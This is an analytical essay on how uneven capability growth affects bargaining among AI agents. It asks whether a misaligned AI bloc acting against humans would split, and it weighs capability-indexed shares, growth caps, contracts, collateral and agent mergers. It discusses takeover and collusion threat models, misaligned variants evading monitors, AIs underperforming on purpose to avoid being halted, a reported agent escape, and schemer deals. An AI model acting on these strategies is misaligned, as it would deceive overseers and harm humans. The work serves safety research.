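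In extended versions of the model, attacks become less attractive when an agent has more rivals to defeat or doesn't know whether it is ahead. Frequent changes of leader and unreleased AI models would both make an agent less sure of its rank.

Public scores do not yet show a compounding lead at the top. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which could be an early sign that AI is speeding up research. But Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point", and OpenAI caught up almost immediately. The lag of open-weight models has grown by a month, which is weak evidence of divergence further down the rankings.

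### Four ways to reach the same gap

Suppose two agents start with equal capability. One doubles its capability every six months and the other every eight. After two years, the first has doubled four times and the second three times, so they have 16 and 8 times their starting capability. After four years, they have 256 and 64 times their starting capability.

A single measurement would not reveal this trend. Two agents that both double every six months, with one six months behind, can also stand at 16 to 8 after two years, but their ratio is still two to one two years later, at 256 to 128. The next table adds two other ways to reach a ratio of two to one. In the third row, each agent quadruples its capability once a year, but their upgrades come six months apart. In the last row, the agents stay equal until one suddenly doubles its capability.

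| First agent's share of their combined capability | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Different doubling times | 50% | 54% | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| Alternating leads | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Sudden upgrade | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

Suppose two agents would together earn 100 every six months without an agreement, divided in proportion to capability, and 110 with one. If the gap in their capabilities stays constant, splitting the 110 about 72 to 38 suits both agents indefinitely.

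If the agents' capabilities double at different rates, no fixed split lasts. An equal split of 55 each would hold for about seven months, after which the faster-growing agent could earn more alone. But that agent's share of capability rises by less than one percentage point a month, so the agents have time to anticipate the change and revise the terms.

If the agents are patient, an equal split does not need revision when the lead alternates. The agent in front could earn 67 alone, but six months later it would earn only 33. It therefore prefers a permanent 55 if its discount factor for six months is at least 0.54. However, it might use its turn in front to stop the other agent's next upgrade, and it would then have no reason to accept an equal split.

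Within a day, a sudden upgrade raises what one agent could earn alone from 50 to 67, and the equal split fails at once. If both agents know the date, the weaker one may act before the upgrade arrives. The earlier section on commitment problems explains how large the shift must be to rule out every deal. If only the stronger agent knows, the terms cannot change in advance, and afterwards it may have to prove its new strength, as Dow proved its low costs in the bromine price war. An upgrade to a model that both agents run would avoid the problem, because each would still have 50 per cent of their combined capability.

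## Would uneven growth break up a bloc of AI agents?

Suppose several AI agents with different goals act together against human interests. If one then grows faster than the others, would the bloc split, and would humans gain from the split? Nobody has observed such a bloc, so the arguments rely on theory and historical analogy.

A cartel earns its profits repeatedly, from customers who stay in the market. A bloc of AI agents might instead end human control once and then divide what it won. Its members would no longer have a common opponent, and the strongest could demand new terms. An agent that expects to be weak by then has reason to worry about the division before it joins.

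### The case that they would hold together

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that 20 superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. Each would gain more from sharing the winnings than from fighting, unless their goals were exactly opposed. Yudkowsky also expects them to predict one another well enough to rely on a deal. Humans could not join it because they could not reason reliably about the AIs' code.

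Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* without relying on unusual abilities. Powerful rivals can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail than with a weaker party, so they have more chances to protect their interests. The essay imagines a tribe that offers to help one colonising nation against another in return for protection. The two nations meet far more often than either meets the tribe, so the second nation learns of the offer and makes a better one.

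A commenter on the essay objects that colonial powers often fought each other, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, probably in part because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asks in reply how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides. The Cherokee are a doubtful example of success, since the United States expelled most of them from their land in the 1830s.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, considers other cases in which one party coordinates much better than another, such as humans and cats. Cats get much of what they want from humans, but humans also cooperate to spay them, and cats have no say in it. A party that cannot negotiate may therefore still live well, but cats do so largely because people are fond of them.

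### What uneven growth changes

Ruthenis assumes that the AIs are about equally capable. If they are not, the reasons for leaving humans out of the deal start to also apply to the weaker AIs. An agent that has fallen far behind may be unable to check a stronger partner's code or keep up with its negotiations.

Dividing the gains also becomes harder. Suppose two agents and humanity together have resources worth 100. If each agent makes its own deal with humans, the agents get 40 each and humans keep 20. If the agents act together, they can take all 100, which they plan to split equally.

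Both agents know, however, that the first will be much stronger by the time they divide the gains. The first could then fight and keep 80, leaving the second with 10 and destroying the other 10. The second agent can therefore count on no more than 20, so it prefers the 40 that humans offer. The first agent cannot credibly promise it 50, which is the commitment problem that Powell's condition describes.

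The first agent could save the bloc by giving the second agent resources in advance. The second agent would join if it received at least 20 before the joint action and could still expect 20 afterwards. The first agent may not have that much to give while humans still control most resources.

The outcome also depends on whether the second agent trusts humans. If the agent gets nothing when humans break their word, their offer of 40 is worth more than 20 only if the agent thinks they are more than 50 per cent likely to honour it.

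If the agents can bind themselves to the equal split, it will hold even if their relative strength later changes. They might bind themselves by inspecting each other's code or by merging into a single successor, which the next section examines. But they could also use this ability to make binding threats. If each commits to demanding 60 of the 100 before learning of the other's demand, they cannot agree, even though both would have accepted 50.

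### Agents that differ by design

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion becomes harder as AI systems differ more in capabilities, knowledge and roles, and that having more systems can also make it harder. He is discussing systems that answer questions, where some propose answers and others look for faults.

A single honest critic may be enough to expose a misleading answer. If each of ten critics has a 90 per cent chance of going along with a deception, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 35 per cent. With 20 critics, it is 12 per cent. If the critics all run the same model, the chance could stay close to 90 per cent however many there are.

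Drexler claims that designers can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails, while Yudkowsky describes agents that pursue their own long-term goals and choose whom to deal with, so they disagree less directly than it seems. Uneven growth could help Drexler's approach by making systems less alike. It could also defeat the approach if one system became so capable that the critics checking its answers could no longer judge them.

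In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein suggests that AIs with very different designs might find it harder to act together against humans.

### When today's system expects to be replaced

AI developers regularly replace their models with more capable ones, so a current model is likely to be overtaken. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers a model that is misaligned (its goals conflict with its developer's) but has at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its successor may be strong enough to take over but have quite different goals.

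The early model could help its successor and hope for a reward, but the successor does not exist yet, so it cannot promise one. Humans, by contrast, can negotiate with the model now. Redwood Research compares the model to someone in a besieged city who considers helping the attackers, and notes that such traitors have had mixed success.

Under the proposed deal, the model would reveal its misalignment, stop undermining safety research and report security flaws it knows about. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation that represents the model's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

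How much humans must offer the model depends on how it values resources. If it values them in proportion to their amount, a 1 per cent chance of controlling everything is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 1 per cent share. If it also thinks humans are only 40 per cent likely to keep their promise, they must offer at least 2.5 per cent. No company can credibly promise that much of the world's future resources. But if the value of resources to the model rises only with the square root of their amount, an offer of about 0.06 per cent is enough, even with the same doubt about humans.

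Redwood Research considers human credibility the main obstacle to deals with AI systems. AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot enforce a contract in court. Developers also sometimes train models on invented facts, which gives a model reason to doubt that an offer is real. Merely negotiating may reveal the model's misalignment to a developer that could then retrain it without paying. The infrastructure for such deals is still lacking, according to *Agenda*, a proposal for building it.

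Humans have a similar difficulty verifying the model's promises. They can check a security flaw it reports, but it is much harder to tell whether it has held back its best ideas.

The model may also have no reason to make a deal with humans if its successor will share its goals, because it loses nothing by being replaced. Redwood Research suggests that developers could make shared goals less likely by changing important parts of training, such as the data, between generations.

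### Shifts in power between AIs and humans

Goldstein's main argument applies the same commitment problem to conflict between humans and AIs, so it treats any bloc of AIs as a single side. Humans are the declining side, because AIs would gain strength from more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly, and their own work on improving AI. AIs that expected humans to attack early might attack first.

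Some compromises would shift power, such as letting AIs improve themselves a little or getting them to accept an off switch. The same problem could arise within a bloc when one member asks the others for more computing power. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities, but the analysis covers only AIs about as powerful as humans, because far stronger ones would have little to fear from a war.

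In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether humans can stay at least as well off as they were before AI if the AI does not care about them. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. The AI will leave humans at most a share of 1 − θ, because that is all their help is worth to it. If humans can also impose a loss equal to a fraction γ of the AI's maximum output, the limit rises to 1 − θ + γ.

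The human payoff from a share x of resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, they need only 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before. Without a way to impose costs, they can get more than 20 per cent only if θ is below 0.8.

#### When humans would halt an AI

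Mohseni then lets humans stop an AI from becoming more capable and independent, which would preserve the present agreement. Humans do so if they expect the next agreement to be worse.

Suppose θ is now 0.6, s is 5, and humans have 30 per cent of the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.78. In the next period, s will rise to 10, but θ will rise to 0.95. The AI will then leave humans at most 5 per cent, for a payoff of no more than 0.39, so they halt it. Both sides would have done better with a binding promise to leave humans 20 per cent, which would have raised the human payoff to 0.86 and given the AI 80 per cent instead of 70.

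An AI that cared enough about humans would not need to make such a promise. But Mohseni finds that moderate care can make halting more common, because it may improve the present agreement and give humans more to protect.

A policy of halting any AI that becomes too capable also gives capable AIs, even aligned ones, a reason to appear weaker. Humans hoping to divide a bloc might therefore not know which member was becoming more capable.

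### Which AIs would spread?

Mohseni's result on selection compares aligned AI variants, which leave some resources to humans, with misaligned ones, which leave none. Each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 20 per cent and keep 80 per cent. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 80 per cent of what the caught ones hold, misaligned variants keep 60 per cent on average, less than aligned ones, and die out. If monitors catch only a fifth, misaligned variants keep 84 per cent on average and spread.

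The danger is greater if the monitors come from the same AI population, because detection then gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants when these are rare, the variants take over once they exceed 50 per cent of the population. If monitors catch only 30 per cent, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

The model suggests that uneven growth could make a bloc of AI agents more united against humans. If the agents that leave humans nothing grow fastest, those most willing to side with humans will lose influence. However, the model does not cover bargaining between agents with different goals, so it cannot show whether a bloc would keep its agreement.

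This weakens another argument from the comments on Ruthenis's essay, that partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition with humans against other AIs. Mohseni also finds that AIs that care about humans have reason to let others give to them, since a gift from any one AI benefits all the AIs that care. In equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has.

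### Would humans gain from a split?

A split could let humans bargain with one side or get both sides to compete for human help. In Mohseni's model, competition raises the human share to its limit of 1 − θ.

The table compares this with a bloc that bargains as one party and has all the bargaining power. It assumes that s is 5, that humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, and that they can keep supplying their labour with as little as 5 per cent of the resources.

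| AI independence (θ) | Human payoff facing a united bloc, compared with before AI | Human payoff when two AIs compete for their help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 137% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

On these assumptions, a split in the bloc helps humans a great deal if it happens while the AIs still need them. If the bloc stays together until the AIs are fully independent, a later quarrel over the gains does not help humans at all.

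The quarrel could also lead to a damaging war. Goldstein points out that data centres may be inside cities, so attacks on AI systems could kill many civilians. He is discussing a war between humans and AIs, but the same applies if AIs attack each other's data centres. Even a split that began with a human alliance could lead to such a war, because the stronger agent might attack before the alliance could restrain it.

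Alternatively, one agent might defeat the others and face no rival that could offer humans better terms. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about a single powerful AI and finds that, under fairly weak conditions, one that seeks resources would not take everything. This is partly because a ruler with a lasting stake in a society's output gains by leaving people able to produce. That reason no longer applies if humans produce nothing the AI wants. Even an AI that took less than everything could leave humans worse off than before.

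Humans may also be divided. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups of people can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without an agreement. A small group that controlled a scarce input, such as advanced chips, could still get good terms, but it would not have to share them with everyone else.

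## Which arrangements could survive a shift in strength?

Members who expect one of them to outgrow the rest can try to agree in advance on how to respond. They could tie shares to strength, limit how strong any member may become, bind themselves with contracts or pledged assets, or merge into a single agent. Each arrangement raises the questions of whether members can measure strength, whether they can enforce the promise, whether the rule rewards a race to grow, and who loses if the arrangement works.

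### Shares that follow strength

Under a capability-indexed rule, the members recalculate their shares by a fixed formula as their measured capabilities change. In the simplest version, each member's share equals its fraction of the group's total capability.

In an earlier example, two agents could earn a total of 100 every six months without an agreement, divided in proportion to capability, and 110 with one. Under the indexed rule, each agent always gets 10 per cent more than it could earn alone. If the first agent doubles its capability overnight, it gets 73 under the agreement instead of the 67 it could earn alone, and the second gets 37 instead of 33. An equal split would have failed at once, but here the stronger agent has no reason to leave. The rule therefore needs little enforcement to stop members from leaving openly, though they could still cheat secretly.

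The rule works less well if the agents could fight for everything. In the earlier commitment-problem example, the declining side could get 6 by fighting today, and the rising side's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. If shares followed each side's chance of winning, the declining side would receive 0.7 now and 0.2 in every later period. Those shares are worth only 2.5, so the declining side would still fight. Indexed shares prevent this fight only if the rising side's chance of winning rises no higher than about 0.41.

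Indexing also pays members to grow even when growth adds nothing to the group's income. Suppose each unit of capability costs an agent 1 every six months and only relative capability matters. Without an agreement, each agent would buy 25 units to compete for the 100. With an indexed agreement, each would buy 27.5, because they would be sharing 110. The agreement adds 10 to their joint income, but they spend half of that on the extra capability.

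Tying shares less closely to capability would slow the race but bring back the rising member's grievance. If the agents split half of their joint income of 110 equally and the other half according to capability, an agent twice as capable as its partner would get 64, less than the 67 it could earn alone. To keep that agent, the members would have to split nearly two thirds of the income according to capability.

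Members also gain by appearing stronger than they are, as oil exporters did when they raised their stated reserves. An AI agent could appear stronger by training specifically for the test or secretly getting help from a better model. Strength is also hard to measure when members are honest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

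Members that fall behind lose under this rule because their shares shrink automatically. If the group is a bloc acting against humans, humans also lose, because the rule helps the bloc stay together.

### Limits on growth

Members that agree to stop growing at a set level have less need to revise their shares. Existing proposals of this kind are for humans managing AI, but a bloc of AIs that tried to restrain its own members would face some of the same difficulties.

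Goldstein proposes measuring and capping AI capabilities to address two causes of war between humans and AIs. Better measurement makes the two sides less likely to disagree about who would win. A cap limits the shifts in power that make a bargain hard to keep.

In November 2026 AI developers began to discuss a specific way to compare their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

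Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

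OpenAI wants developers to share limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

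In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, in which the model later practises tasks such as writing code.

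A model's pretraining result can be a poor guide to its overall capability. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

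Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily game the measure by changing their training so that the perplexity score gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than no limit, and harder to game than a rule that only requires developers to argue that their models are safe.

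The third objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would therefore also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving AI capabilities, rather than what that work produces. This limit has a loophole too, because companies could relabel the work as something else. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work towards the limit than miss work that speeds up progress.

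Outside inspectors could make either kind of limit easier to enforce. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host independent evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

A bloc of AI agents would need comparable inspections, because a limit gives members a reason to appear weak, as a policy of halting capable AIs does. An agent can also fail a test on purpose more easily than it can pass one beyond its ability.

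A limit also affects members unequally. If it were set at the leader's level, a member five points behind on Epoch AI's index would catch up in about four months at the recent pace of progress. A leader might therefore accept a limit only if it expected a fight otherwise, like the self-restraining rising states discussed earlier. Agents outside the pact could keep growing, much as Brazil's tin mines did.

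### Contracts and pledged assets

A contract could make a promise binding if something outside the parties enforces it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can write useful contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Their experiment, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a board of 16 red, blue and green squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips.

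A player scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left if it reaches the opposite corner, and nothing otherwise. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can finish alone, and on another 20, each needs the other's chips. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player needs help.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both far behind the best models of late 2026. In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises. On average, players failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments, with a range from 1 per cent for Haiku to 94 per cent for the smaller Qwen model.

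Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- In a coded trading contract, the players agreed which squares they would pay for. Another model turned the terms into code, and the game carried out the payments automatically.
- In a plain-language trading contract, the other model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether a move was covered.
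- In a points contract, a player promised up to 20 of its points to the other if it finished.

Coded trading contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79 per cent of games with a coded contract, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with a plain-language contract. The plain-language contracts covered about as many squares, but players who had one proposed half as many further trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

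The unequal boards are the most relevant to a bloc with a strong member. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A self-interested strong agent would therefore have had little reason to sign one, although the models accepted contracts of all kinds 86 per cent of the time. Points contracts could favour the stronger side more. When the red player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on these boards, it gained 7.4 points on average from the deal.

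These results show that contracts can help agents when enforcement is certain, but not how agents would enforce a contract against a member that had become stronger than the enforcer. The players also played each board only once, with their relative strength fixed, so nobody had to honour terms that a later change had made unattractive. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that coded contracts may work less well when the parties cannot foresee every outcome.

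#### Something to lose

Under a coded contract in CT-Bench, a player that could not make a promised payment immediately scored zero, so its whole score served as collateral.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that two agents plan to split 100 equally but the first will later be able to take 80 by fighting. It would gain 30 by breaking its promise, so it would have to pledge an asset worth more than 30, to be forfeited if it did. The first agent would get the asset back if it kept its word, unlike a side payment made in advance. But someone must hold the asset where the first agent cannot seize it, and there may be no such holder once a bloc has displaced humans.

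Agents could also agree on what happens if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that they might honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the example, this would save the 10 that a real fight would destroy, but it would not restore the equal split, because the simulation would still favour the stronger agent.

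Agents might also make tougher demands if conflict were less damaging. One condition the Center considers is that each agent must demand only what it would have demanded if the other had refused to take part.

### Merging into one agent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argues that AIs could cooperate more closely than people can by merging. They would negotiate a compromise between their goals and jointly build a successor to pursue it. Wei Dai expects merging to take fewer resources and work better for AIs than anything comparable does for humans.

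The writer Scott Alexander describes a version called a value handshake. Two superintelligences, one built to make paperclips and the other thumbtacks, agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single agent that weights paperclips at 60 per cent and thumbtacks at 40. The merged agent can use each resource for the product it suits better, and it has no internal division for a third party to exploit.

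A merger could solve the commitment problem because no separate parties would remain to renegotiate. In the example with the jump from 0.3 to 0.8, both sides preferred a permanent 65–35 split to an immediate fight, but the rising side would have rejected that split one period later. If the two sides became one agent that devoted 65 per cent of its resources to the declining side's goals, neither could later demand more. They would also have no reason to outgrow each other after the merger, though both might race to grow before it fixed their shares.

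#### Objections to merging

The rising side might prefer to wait. It accepts 35 per cent in this example only because the declining side would otherwise fight at once. If the declining side could not fight, the rising side might take 35 per cent today and 70 per cent from the next period on, which is worth 6.65 out of 10. It would then reject any merger that gave it less than about two thirds, including one with weights based on each side's present chance of winning.

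Another objection is that many AIs may have no explicit goals to combine. A neural network's goals may be spread through the same parts that do its reasoning. Wei Dai replies that the agents could isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs, without writing the goals down as formulas. To agree on the weights, though, they would probably have to understand those parts.

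Wei Dai also suggests that AIs with separable goals might outcompete the rest because they can merge, and that simple goals would make merging easier. This would be bad for humans if the AIs with the simplest goals cared least about people.

Each side must also verify that the successor has the agreed goals and that the other side has not kept back resources or a copy of itself. This is harder for the declining side, which also needs the merger more.

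A goal's weight can also differ from its share of resources. An agent that maximises a 60–40 weighted sum of two goals will spend everything on the first if every extra unit of resources is equally useful to both, but only about 69 per cent if the value of resources to each goal rises with the square root of their amount. The parties therefore have to agree on how the successor values resources for each goal, as well as on the weights.

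### When the merging agents disagree about the future

Fixed weights may also waste an opportunity when the parties have different beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two parties who build a machine to act for both. Critch calls the machine's policy Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off, by that party's own beliefs, without making the other worse off.

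Critch proved that such a machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time towards the party that better predicts what the machine observes. If the starting weights are w₁ and w₂, and the parties gave the observations so far probabilities P₁ and P₂, the first party's current weight is

w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂).

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

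With fixed equal weights, the robot would cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. If the weights can shift and the cake looks red, Alice's weight rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the robot gives her the whole cake. If the cake looks green, Bob gets it all. Before the robot looks, each sees a 90 per cent chance of getting the whole cake, worth 30. Each therefore expects 27 and prefers this plan to an equal division. Critch shows that no fixed weights can do as well for both.

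Two AI agents could make the same kind of bet about growth. Suppose the first is confident that its next upgrade will work and the second doubts it. A merger that gives the first agent's goals more weight if the upgrade works could satisfy both, and the first would have less reason to wait for the upgrade before merging.

Small differences in belief can eventually shift most of the weight to one agent. If two agents began with equal weight, and one gave each of ten events a 60 per cent chance while the other gave each 50 per cent, the first agent's weight would rise to 86 per cent if all ten happened.

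An agent's weight depends on how accurately it predicts, not on its strength. So if two agents both expect one of them to grow, their weights stay the same when it does. The theorem assumes that each agent knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, which may be rare among agents that can share all their data.

The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A machine that ignores one party is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain from what each could get without a merger. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate what it could get in order to win a larger weight. In an ordinary cartel, the others could correct this mistake at the next renewal, but a merger would make it permanent.
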